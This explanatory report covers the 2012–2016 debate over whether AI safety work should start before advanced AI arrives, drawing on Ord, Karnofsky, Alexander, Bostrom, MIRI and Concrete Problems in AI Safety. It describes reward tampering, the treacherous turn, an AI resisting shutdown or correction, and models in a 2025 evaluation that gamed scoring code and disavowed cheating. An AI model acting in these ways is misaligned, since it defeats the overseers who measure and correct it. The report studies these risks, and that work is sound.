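# The case for building the AI safety field early, before anyone knew when advanced AI would come

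## The question of timing as it stood in 2012 to 2016

AI safety is the field of research that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Between 2012 and 2016, the people discussed in this report used the term mostly for work on the risks from AI that did not exist yet. Such systems would be able to do most of what humans can do, or far more, and might cause harm by accident or in the wrong hands. A small group of researchers and funders argued that this work should begin at once, even if the technology might be decades away. Others, including some of the best-known AI researchers of the time, thought it was much too early.

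The first group worried most about an accident in which a system pursues exactly the goal its designers wrote down, but that goal is the wrong one. Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave an example for lay readers. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games by choosing whatever controller inputs raised its score. A far more capable learner acting in the real world might alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum, then stop anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change. Tests on a weaker version could look fine, because it would never find this shortcut. Researchers call the task of giving a system goals that fit human ones "alignment". Karnofsky did not think the risks applied to the AI of 2016, which is why timing became an issue.

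### A very small field

Two institutes did nearly all the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was founded in 2005. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and brought the subject to a much wider public. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the two most careful analyses of timing, also worked there.

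Seb Farquhar's funding overview, a guest post for AI Impacts (2017), put the combined AI safety spending of MIRI and the Oxford institute in 2014 at $1.75 million. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives somewhat higher figures, with $1,237,557 in revenue for MIRI in 2014 and a budget of about $1 million for the Oxford institute in 2013, but the Oxford budget also covered other threats to humanity. Either way, the whole field cost about as much as a couple of university research groups. The blogger Peter (2016) recalled in *The AI Safety Landscape* that in mid-2014 Yudkowsky could still complain with some plausibility that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on the problem.

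The field grew quickly from 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit in Boston, to pass on to researchers. GiveWell reported that more than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total. By 2016 Farquhar counted over 50 organisations with some explicit AI safety programme and estimated total spending at perhaps $6.6 million. That was still tiny compared with that year's equity deals with AI start-ups, which came to about $5 billion on provisional data from AI Impacts.

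Two people outside the institutes did much to shape the argument about timing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote about it on his widely read blog. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, ran the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), which had far more money to give than the field had ever had. He was skeptical at first, and in early 2014 Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) were still debating by email how a funder should think about the far future.

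### The objection that it was too early

The best-known analogy for the objection came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. There might one day be a Martian colony with people dying of pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said this was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". On 9 March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him telling a conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

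Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, seems to have held a milder view. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun said in a filmed talk that human-level AI was not near, that important issues would arise once it was, and that people should talk about them but not act yet. LeCun may have put this more carefully than the commenter's summary does.

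Ng's version of the objection assumes that advanced AI is centuries away, so anyone who expects it in thirty years can dismiss it. People who took the risk seriously made a stronger version that does not depend on so long a wait. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had long given weight to the idea that AI methods would change so much before the critical moment that "any technical work done today will have a very low likelihood of being relevant". GiveWell raised a separate worry in 2015, that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away and that other people would do the most important work anyway as those risks approached, which would make the early efforts redundant or comparatively inefficient.

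Together, these points make a serious case for waiting. Even if AI could end human life, nobody in 2015 knew what kind of system would pose the danger, so a safeguard built for the systems of 2015 would probably not fit it. When the danger was near, many more people would work on it, with better tools and with systems close to the dangerous one to study. They would do in a year what the pioneers could not do in ten, and the pioneers could have spent those ten years on a problem they could already see clearly. Someone could accept everything *Superintelligence* says about the danger and still think this. Karnofsky more or less did. He had long considered the cause important and neglected, but he held back because he doubted that anyone could do anything useful about it.

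It is hard to say how common the view was. Muehlhauser's *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015) labels each reply by the point in dispute. Six of his own nine replies, including those to Ng and LeCun, are labelled "timelines", meaning estimates of how long it will be until AI has transformative effects. Most of the six have other labels too, so critics often doubted the danger as well as the timing. In 2016, Karnofsky's staff asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent people they suspected of being strong sceptics declined to talk.

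### How far away people thought it was

The argument relied heavily on one survey. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) described it as a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median for the "Top 100" researchers among them was 2050. Ord estimated from this that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

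The published paper, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, has 170 responses to 549 invitations. These are the median years by group:

| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
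| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The headline date of 2040 depends heavily on the second row. People who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence already think it worth pursuing, and they supplied over two-fifths of the answers. The "Top 100" figure comes from only 29 people. Individual answers also varied widely. The mean for the 50% mark was 2081, four decades after the median, because some respondents named very distant years. Müller and Bostrom warned that such predictions are often inaccurate and tend to fall about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also shows how uncertain the dates were. Its median on the most similar question was 2057, later than in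 the earlier surveys its organisers knew of, despite several years of rapid progress. However, the organisers had also changed the definition.

Respondents were also asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity. The most-cited authors gave an average probability of 8% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and the whole sample gave 18%. So a fair number of experts thought advanced AI was decades away and still saw a real chance of disaster, which makes timing a hard question.

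In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) trusted the surveys only a little. He argued that respondents gave off-the-cuff answers without breaking the question into parts, that people who answer such surveys may be unusually keen on the technology, and that they may have ignored how fast the field was growing. He preferred to ask about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is broader than human-level AI because it includes a system that only speeds up science, if the speedup is large enough to cause such a change. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more.

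He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. It came largely from long discussions with three young researchers who were his friends (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) about which unsolved problems stood between the AI of 2016 and transformative AI. The list looked short enough that a few breakthroughs might be sufficient. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away, and said there was no solid basis for an estimate. The 10% was a minimum for planning, and it is consistent with a median date of 2040 or 2050. Forecasts have not converged since. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed that spring, gave a median of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100.

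### Where the disagreement lay

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how few resources it receives relative to its importance), and tractability (how much good additional work could do). If advanced AI is far off, the problem is somewhat less important, but Karnofsky thought the stakes more than made up for discounting it to a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years." The budgets showed that the problem was neglected, although he conceded that the big AI laboratories might end up covering everything themselves. The timing objection applies mainly to tractability, which he had always doubted.

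Alexander located the disagreement in much the same place by another route. In a post of 2015 on his blog Slate Star Codex, "No time like the present for AI safety work", he cut the case into five steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so much more powerful than humanity that our survival depends on its goals matching ours.
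4. Research that improves our chances of getting those goals right is possible now.
5. Since we can start now, we probably should, because waiting for a clear and present need is unwise.

He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and around 50% confident in the last two. His commenters mostly agreed, with hardly any disputing the first three steps and many seeing no point in worrying yet. The first three steps use "eventually" or a similar word and give no dates, which makes them easy to accept but no help in deciding when to begin.

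The commenters argued against step four by analogy with computer security. If Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. Alexander replied that some problems, such as a learner tampering with its own reward, affect very broad classes of minds regardless of the details of the machine. On step five, he argued that the later, better-informed researchers might get misleading evidence or too little time, especially in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability in days to months.

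If the 50% applies to each of the last two steps, and each figure assumes the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of a little over 20%, which may seem low for a conclusion worth campaigning for. Alexander answered that the world had just paid the boxer Floyd Mayweather, for one fight, ten times what it had spent on AI risk in all of history. He argued that a one-in-five chance of helping to avert extinction deserved more money. This is a good argument for spending a few million dollars, but it gives much less support to his further claim that the work was as important as curing diseases or detecting asteroids. That claim needs a reason to expect actual progress.

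### Early work, early arrival, and two levels of work

Much of the debate confused early work with work aimed at early arrival. *Early work* is done long before advanced AI arrives, whenever that turns out to be. Work aimed at *early arrival* is a bet that advanced AI will come soon. A professor who trained students in 2015 for a danger she expected in 2060 was doing early work. A colleague who studied the neural networks of 2015 because he expected those methods to become dangerous by 2025 was aiming at early arrival, and if he was right, his work was not especially early.

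*Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short EA Forum topic page, gives two reasons to focus on near-term risks, and both support planning for AI to arrive early. We see near-term risks more clearly, and only people working now can deal with them, whereas others can deal with later ones. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models depended on the second reason.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for dropping the argument that it was "too early" to work on AI safety. He saw a chance of transformative AI within 20 years, so the work might not be early at all. After more conversations about open technical problems, he had also come to think that much of the work was worth doing however long the wait. Only the second reason defends early work as such, and a critic who expects transformative AI in 2080 has to answer it.

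The other distinction is between *object-level* and *meta-level* work. Object-level work, such as technical safety research, deals with the risk directly. Meta-level work improves or enlarges later work by recruiting people, training them, and choosing what to work on. Ord built his 2014 analysis around this distinction and named five effects that make the value of an hour's labour depend on when it is done.

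- Nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to make out its shape, so specific work on it is worth more the later it comes.
- Course setting: if a long effort is heading the wrong way, turning it sooner saves more of the effort.
- Self-improvement, by which he meant people and organisations and not AI: a lasting gain in skill, efficiency or influence pays off over more years if it comes sooner.
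- Growth: money can earn returns and supporters can recruit supporters, so that an hour of movement building early on might yield a hundred hours later.
- Serial depth: some research consists of steps that have to follow one another, and a crowd of people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Only nearsightedness counts in favour of waiting, but Ord thought it could be a very strong reason. He wrote that it was "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk, tackle the right one badly, or duplicate what others would do anyway. He thought labour that produced growth or set a better direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. These are one philosopher's rough estimates, not based on a model, and he invited others to build one.

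On direct research, then, Ord was closer to Ng than one would expect from a colleague of Bostrom's. He advised doing more meta-level work in the coming decade and leaving more of the direct research for later decades. He made exceptions for early direct research that served some other purpose, such as finding out whether the risk was credible or giving the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. He also thought a movement would be extremely hard to keep together for long if everything it discussed stayed abstract.

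## Whether early research would miss its target

To explain nearsightedness, Ord imagined a researcher who thinks AI is the largest threat to humanity and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another threat mattered more, or that the danger lay in a different part of AI. Mainstream AI researchers may have been about to solve her problem anyway, or regulation may have been better to work on. Ord blamed her for leaving herself "at the mercy of bad luck" when she could have waited until she knew more about what mattered, not for failing to foresee any of this. Later in the essay he added that early researchers also miss out on tools people may build in the meantime that make the same work much easier.

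### How the doubts multiply

Ord did not show how he arrived at his figure of less than a tenth for early specific research. It doesn't take extreme pessimism to get there, because the losses multiply. The following figures are only illustrative:

- 0.5 for the chance that the work addresses the right risk, and the right part of it
- 0.4 for the chance that nobody else would have done it in time
- 0.5 because later tools would let someone do the same work in half the time

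The product, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, is 0.1. Someone could give the researcher a 50% chance of being on target and a 40% chance of doing something others would not have done, and still conclude that her decade of work is worth one year of later work.

This calculation overstates the later researcher's advantage, though, because it assumes that she faces none of these doubts. In 2035 she might also pick the wrong part of the problem or repeat what others are doing. If she has a 0.8 chance of avoiding each of those mistakes, her figure is 0.64, and the early work is worth about a sixth of hers. The early researcher's figure should also be lower than 0.1, because a problem that clearly matters attracts other people, so she is most likely to duplicate their work when she has picked the right problem.

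More importantly, a researcher can choose her problem. If she finds one that is 90% likely to matter whatever the AI looks like, and 80% likely to be ignored by everyone else, the product of the three factors rises to 0.36, even if later tools halve the effort. Most replies to the timing objection were attempts to find such problems. Ord preferred building general-purpose resources, such as money and influence, which keep their value if the problem changes.

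### When a discovery is worth having early

Bostrom makes a similar argument in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Haggstrom (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. It opens with a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows the winner was capable of accomplishing something important but didn't. Bostrom explains that the value of a discovery lies in having the information sooner. If somebody else would soon have solved the problem, the world gains little, however brilliant the solution. The gain can be very large if people use the solution at once, or if they build on it to do further work that is itself important and urgent.

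Work that can safely wait should therefore wait. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, this applies to many questions in mathematics and philosophy, because people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer them later. But Bostrom put AI safety among the questions where an earlier answer matters a lot.

By Bostrom's standard, early research on a safeguard is useful only if the safeguard would otherwise come too late or if other urgent research depends on it. Suppose a dangerous system will arrive in 2045, and someone would find the necessary safeguard in 2035 anyway. Finding it in 2015 instead makes no difference in 2045 unless other safety researchers build on it in the meantime.

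Haggstrom found a puzzle in this way of valuing discoveries. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of the same result, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. He assumed for the sake of argument that they had worked independently, that the second proof added nothing to the first, and that if neither group had found a proof, it would have taken another ten years. On these assumptions, neither group made the proof arrive sooner, because the other group had it too. Each group's work was therefore worthless by Bostrom's measure, even though together they brought the proof forward by ten years.

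The same puzzle applies to discounting the value of work that others would have done anyway. A researcher who takes everyone else's plans as fixed is right to apply this discount, but if every potential AI safety researcher applies it and expects the others to do the work, nobody does it.

A commenter on Haggstrom's post raised the more practical difficulty that people often can't tell when they will need a result. The early Google search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. The commenter wrote that a fifty-year delay in proving the theorem would not have mattered, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. Haggstrom agreed that such judgements are extremely hard, but replied that researchers have to choose their problems somehow and that giving up on these judgements would not help them choose.

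### What Turing could have known in 1945

Alexander's commenters compared early AI safety research to Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, which illustrates how early research could be nearsighted. Turing would have protected the computer he had, and a locked box for punch cards would have been a sensible precaution. But the hacking that later became a serious problem relied on networks, shared machines and software that nobody had built yet.

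In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can detect every possible computer virus. Turing's proof still applied to machines he never saw because it was about computation in general. It did not show how to protect a network, and Turing was not thinking about security when he wrote it. Theory developed long before a technology can therefore stay true and relevant to it while falling far short of a safeguard.

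Alexander defended step four of his argument, that useful research was possible already, on roughly these lines. In the Slate Star Codex post he agreed that nobody in 2015 could write a program to give a 2075 AI a conscience, and said that nobody was proposing to. The goal for the moment was to "figure out the broad category of problem we have to deal with", which he considered more a philosophical task than a technical one. He gave three examples:

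- An AI that learns from rewards may tamper with the reward.
- An AI that decides by formal calculation may give in to anyone who threatens it with a large enough punishment, however incredible the threat. This is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.
- An AI may carry out the letter of an order in a way that its owners would hate.

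Alexander said he would be extremely surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) nor formal decision-making. He was replying to the common claim that we can't know anything about its design. He was arguing for a higher value of the first illustrative figure above, the chance that early research would be on target.

### An AI that changes its own score

Alexander's example of reward tampering begins with patients who have had electrodes implanted in their brains for treatment or research. When the electrodes are in certain regions and the patients have a button that switches on the current, they press it thousands of times an hour and fight anyone who tries to take it away. Alexander explained this with a deliberately simplified account in which the brain registers reward as electrical activity in a few places, and people do whatever raises that activity.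 Food and sex raise it a little, and the electrode raises it far more, so the patients lose interest in everything else. Researchers call this "wireheading".

A computer can have the same flaw. Alexander recalled an evolutionary algorithm that generated programs semi-randomly, scored them, and bred new ones from the best. It ended up with code that broke into the scoring function and set the score to an absurdly high number. He could not find the source for this story. He then imagined an AI built to cure cancer, and the example works step by step:

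1. The designers give the AI a component that measures how much cancer it has cured, and they train it to make that number go up.
2. While the AI is weak, the only way it can raise the number is to cure cancer, so it seems to want what its designers want.
3. Once it is capable enough to find the component and rewrite it, rewriting gives a higher number than any medical research could. It sets the number to the largest its memory can hold.
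4. More memory can hold a larger number, so it goes looking for more memory. A superintelligent AI could take over the world's computers and then start turning other things into computers.

None of these steps depends on the programming language, hardware or learning algorithm. They require that the AI chooses its actions based on a signal, that the signal is stored somewhere, and that the AI can reach it. All three could well be true of a system built in 2075.

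A less secure assumption is that the AI would care about the number itself and not about the cures that the number is supposed to measure. Alexander was aware of this difficulty. His list of questions that researchers could start on at once included a related one, why a person can understand wireheading and feel no urge to get an electrode. If people can learn from rewards and come to value other things, perhaps an AI can too. Alexander wrote that any mind that runs on reinforcement learning has the flaw. His examples do not establish that, but they do show that the question applies to a very wide range of designs and that someone could study it in 2015.

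### Two research agendas

The best evidence that early work was possible would be a list of problems that people could work on. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced one such list on 23 December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) assumed very little about how anyone would build a superintelligent system. They did assume that it would be an agent, meaning something that chooses actions to achieve its goals, and that it would be part of the world it reasons about. They also expected that by default it would try to stop people from correcting it.

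They divided the job of trusting such a system into understanding exactly what problem it should solve and understanding why a particular practical system will solve it. They agreed that the second part had to wait until such systems existed, but thought the first was a theoretical question that people could start on right away.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical foundation for general intelligence like the one computer chess has. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because one move does not necessarily follow from another as steps in a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No real computer can do that, but a programmer who knows about the tree knows what her shortcuts are approximating.

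One of their problems comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. A program playing against an exact copy of itself gets a better result by cooperating, because the copy runs the same code and is certain to make the same move. Standard reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so recommends betrayal. To see that cooperating is better, the program has to work out what would happen if it made a move that it may never make, since it is deterministic. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no theory yet explained how to do that in general, for instance when the other player is the same algorithm in a different programming language, or behaves identically only 98% of the time.

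Another problem was to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Researchers working on it knew of a partial solution but did not find it satisfactory.

They chose their topics with something like Ord's losses in mind. They called program verification, the mathematical checking of software, absolutely crucial, but left it out because plenty of people were working on it. They looked for problems that ordinary AI research might not solve along the way and that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. They also claimed that solutions would help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or a hundred. If they were right about all this, their work would do far better than a tenth.

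Soares and Fallenstein were less convincing on the possibility that the work would turn out to be irrelevant. They answered that all work done in advance carries this risk, and that the choice was between starting now and trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. Ord had already described a third option, which was to build up the field first and do most of the research later. Soares and Fallenstein suspected that reluctance to start came from an irrational fear of wasted effort. That may be true of some critics, but Ord had considered the waste and concluded that it was probably large.

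A commenter in the LessWrong thread *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and said that in his experience even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues took almost the opposite approach. These machine learning researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems they could study through experiments on the systems of the day. They thought that talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation. They assumed that future systems would be similar enough to reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) to have similar problems. Andrew Ng had said, in the interview reproduced in *Superintelligence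 29*, that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas.

Their five problems all concern a robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: its owners can't check every decision, and it has to work out from occasional feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones.
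- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers reward hacking in much more depth than Alexander did. It gives six causes, and wireheading is only one of them. A cleaning robot that can see only part of an office has to rely on an imperfect measure of how clean the office is. A measure can also stop working once a system optimises it. Cleaning normally uses up bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Complicated systems have more bugs to exploit. A reward function that is itself a neural network can give high scores to the wrong things. A feedback loop can magnify an accident, as when a website shows popular adverts in larger type, which gets them more clicks and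 makes them look even more popular. This list is the paper's best reason for thinking that early work could carry over to later systems, because if many separate failures share a few causes, work on one may help with others that nobody has met yet.

The remedies were much less developed. Amodei and colleagues listed ten, called them preliminary, and thought a full solution would be very difficult. They also described flaws in several. Capping the reward stops a system from chasing extremely large payoffs, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Designers can plant a vulnerability as a trip wire, which alerts them if the system exploits it, but a capable system might recognise the trap and do something less obvious.

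Both agendas cite the same piece of evidence, a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to produce a circuit that oscillates and turned part of the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Both teams took this as a warning that a powerful search may find solutions its designers never thought of. People with such different pictures of future AI arrived at the same problem, which is some support for Alexander. But their research plans had little in common, and a student in 2016 would have learned quite different skills depending on which plan they followed. In the same year, Taylor et al. (2016) wrote a second agenda for MIRI, with eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems. It kept two aims from the 2014 agenda, getting a system's values right and making it tolerate its designers' errors. So the broad aims lasted, but within two years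 MIRI had added plans for a much more specific kind of system.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had to be convinced both that the risk was real and that anyone could do something useful about it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains how he became convinced of the first. Until 2012 he thought that experts would have endorsed MIRI's worries if those worries were sound, and that their silence meant they had good counterarguments. His best guess at the counterargument was that advanced AI could be a "tool" that answers questions rather than an "agent" that pursues goals.

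He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it. He expected researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, but it got a good deal of praise, and the criticisms he read did not persuade him. Progress in reinforcement learning also made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he had concluded that the experts he had been deferring to did not exist, because no academic field covered these risks.

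This affects how much to discount early work on the grounds that others would do it anyway. If the problem belongs to no branch of computer science, ordinary research is less likely to solve it. But Karnofsky's reasons for changing his mind were public, and he realized that others might have changed theirs too. For a time he worried that the cause was no longer neglected.

Karnofsky had thought that present technical work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because some of the open problems seemed worth working on however long advanced AI took to arrive. The problems he listed in the 2016 post included learning what people value from how they behave, stopping a system from taking control of its own reward, and detecting when conditions have changed a great deal since training. Solutions might reduce the risk directly or lead to better solutions. They might also clarify what properties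 we want in AI systems of any period. The work might also build a community of researchers, which he thought would be hard without concrete problems.

The last benefit does not depend on the technical results being useful later. It is close to Ord's exception for early research that helps a movement to grow, and a critic could accept it and still expect the research itself to be obsolete by 2040. The other benefits are a more direct answer to the charge of irrelevance, but the evidence for them was mostly Karnofsky's impression from conversations. In June 2016 he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for readers who wanted more detail. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, were the friends whose views had shaped his estimate of when transformative AI might come, so the paper was not independent confirmation. Karnofsky himself acknowledged the danger of an echo chamber.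 He also still thought there were "real questions" about how much worthwhile work there was to do, and that early work might look wasteful in hindsight if accidents proved easy to prevent.

### Naming a problem and making progress on it

Alexander thought it was silly to ask whether basic safety research was possible, because people had already done some successfully. They had mostly identified problems. He said they had also found a couple of answers, but at a much lower technical level than the big questions.

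To show why this was still worth having, he compared it to space travel. We can't build a ship that goes at half the speed of light, but we already know that the speed of light will be the main obstacle to going faster. If people learn to build near-lightspeed ships in 2100, and the fate of the Earth depends on having a faster one by 2120, they will be glad not to have to spend half that time discovering relativity. The comparison is weakened by the fact that relativity came out of ordinary physics rather than preparation for space travel, so by Ord's reckoning a special programme to discover it early would have been largely redundant.

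Pascal's wager is also an awkward example. Alexander pointed out that people had thought about it for 345 years without finding a fully general solution, and concluded that 25 more years was not long. One could equally conclude that starting early doesn't help much with problems of this kind.

Reward hacking is the easiest of the early problems to check against later systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task set-up. METR found that the models seemed to know their users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. The problem has continued. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a reward model (a program that scores another model's answers)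 that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on the results, and several models became fixated on the creatures.

The early researchers anticipated this problem. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems became more complex, and the goblins resulted from two of the six causes they listed, a faulty learned reward and a feedback loop. Soares and Fallenstein warned that a system clever enough to work out what its designers intended would not necessarily pursue it. METR saw something very close to this. These failures all occurred in large language models, which neither team was writing about.

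It is much harder to say whether the early work helped anyone deal with the problem. Part of Alexander's case for relying on philosophy in advance was that he thought a dog-level AI would not learn to hack its own reward mechanism, and even a human-level one might not. Cheating on a test is milder than rewriting one's own reward, but it has appeared in systems that people can run, question and retrain, so researchers in 2025 could do experiments that nobody could have done in 2015. Ord expected later researchers to have this advantage.

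To show that the early work carried over, someone would have to trace a working safeguard back to it and show that people who encountered the problem in 2025 would not have found the safeguard about as quickly on their own. Choosing the right target is not enough. In the illustrative calculation, even complete certainty that reward hacking would matter only raises the first figure from 0.5 to 1, which raises the value of the early work from a tenth of the value of later work to a fifth.

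## Whether a warning would come in time to start later

Most people who called AI safety work premature in 2015 thought it should be done when advanced AI was closer. Waiting is sensible only if the warning time is longer than the preparation time. Warning time runs from the first clear signal that dangerous AI is near until it arrives. Preparation time is how long people need after that signal to agree on what it means, find researchers, do the research and put the results to use.

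A distant date for advanced AI does not make it safe to wait for a clear signal before preparing. Suppose preparation takes ten years, with two to reach agreement and hire people and eight for the research. If the signal comes in 2035 and the dangerous system in 2050, people who wait for the signal are ready in 2045, with five years to spare. Anyone who worked on the same safeguard in 2015 could have done something else. If the signal comes in 2080 and the dangerous system in 2084, people who wait are ready in 2090, six years too late, even though the system arrives 34 years later than in the first case. They needed to start by 2074, six years before the signal.

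Alexander defended his fifth step by giving three reasons not to leave the problem to later researchers, even though they would have a better idea of what advanced AI looked like.

### Good behaviour from weak systems

Later researchers could test real systems, but Alexander thought the tests might mislead them. Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops behaving well once it is too strong for anyone to control. Alexander compared this to heroin, which affects rats much as it affects people. Animals never evolved a defence in hundreds of millions of years, because none was clever enough to make pure heroin until the last century. A brain design that works well in rats and cows therefore has a dangerous flaw in a species that can make the drug.

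An AI with the goal of curing cancer might follow the same pattern. While people can easily shut it down, its best plan is to research new medicines, which people will support. Once they can't, it may achieve its goal better by killing everyone who could get cancer. Its goal would not have changed, and years of good laboratory results would not have revealed the problem.

The rat in Alexander's examples has no way to make heroin, whereas the cancer AI may know of a dangerous option and hold back because it expects people to stop it. Careful testers might deal with the first case by giving a weak system artificial access to the dangerous option, as experimenters do when they give a rat drugs. The second case is much harder to test for, because a system that recognises the test will pass it.

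The argument is weaker if there is a long middle stage in which systems are capable enough to misbehave but not to get away with it. Some would misjudge their chances, and people would catch them. The reward hacking that METR found in 2025 was a warning of this kind, because people could still switch the systems off. That warning is useful only if people find out why the systems cheated. If people just train the systems until the cheating disappears from the tests, the systems may learn which kinds of cheating people can detect.

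### A short gap between human and superhuman

Alexander's next reason was hard takeoff. He quoted the blogger Nathan Taylor, who thought most arguments about AI risk were really about whether takeoff would be hard or soft. A human-level AI with a calculator program, a copy of Wikipedia and extra storage would already have abilities that no human has. With a hundred times the processing power, it could do a day's thinking in about fifteen minutes. If it learned computer science and improved its own code, the improved version might find further improvements, and so on until it reached some limit or became superintelligent. People who had planned to test the first human-level systems thoroughly would then have only days or months to do so.

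He also suspected that even this understated the problem. Suppose two hundred eyes would let a species dominate the world, but extra eyes were useless below that number. The first eye is hard to evolve and the rest only repeat it, yet no species would reach two hundred for a very long time because the steps in between wouldn't help. Intelligence might be similar. Humans diverged from other apes within a couple of million years, which Alexander thought was long enough to enlarge a brain but not to redesign it. In that case, building the first AI as clever as a rat might take most of the discoveries needed for a superhuman one, and the warning would be a rat-level AI that hardly anyone found alarming.

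This is a reason to take short warnings seriously, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Large brains require animals to eat a lot, and Alexander pointed out that computers don't have this restriction. But computers need chips, electricity and money. If going from rat-level to human-level AI takes ten thousand times more of all three, somebody has to build the factories and power stations first, which takes years and is easy to notice.

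### Two months for human language

Alexander's last reason is that research can take much longer than expected, which doesn't depend on anything strange about AI. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, leading researchers made a plan for reaching human-level AI and gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language. Nearly sixty years later, in 2015, people were still making progress on machine translation. Alexander thought that assuming 25 years, the time until the survey's median date, was plenty for AI safety might be the same mistake.

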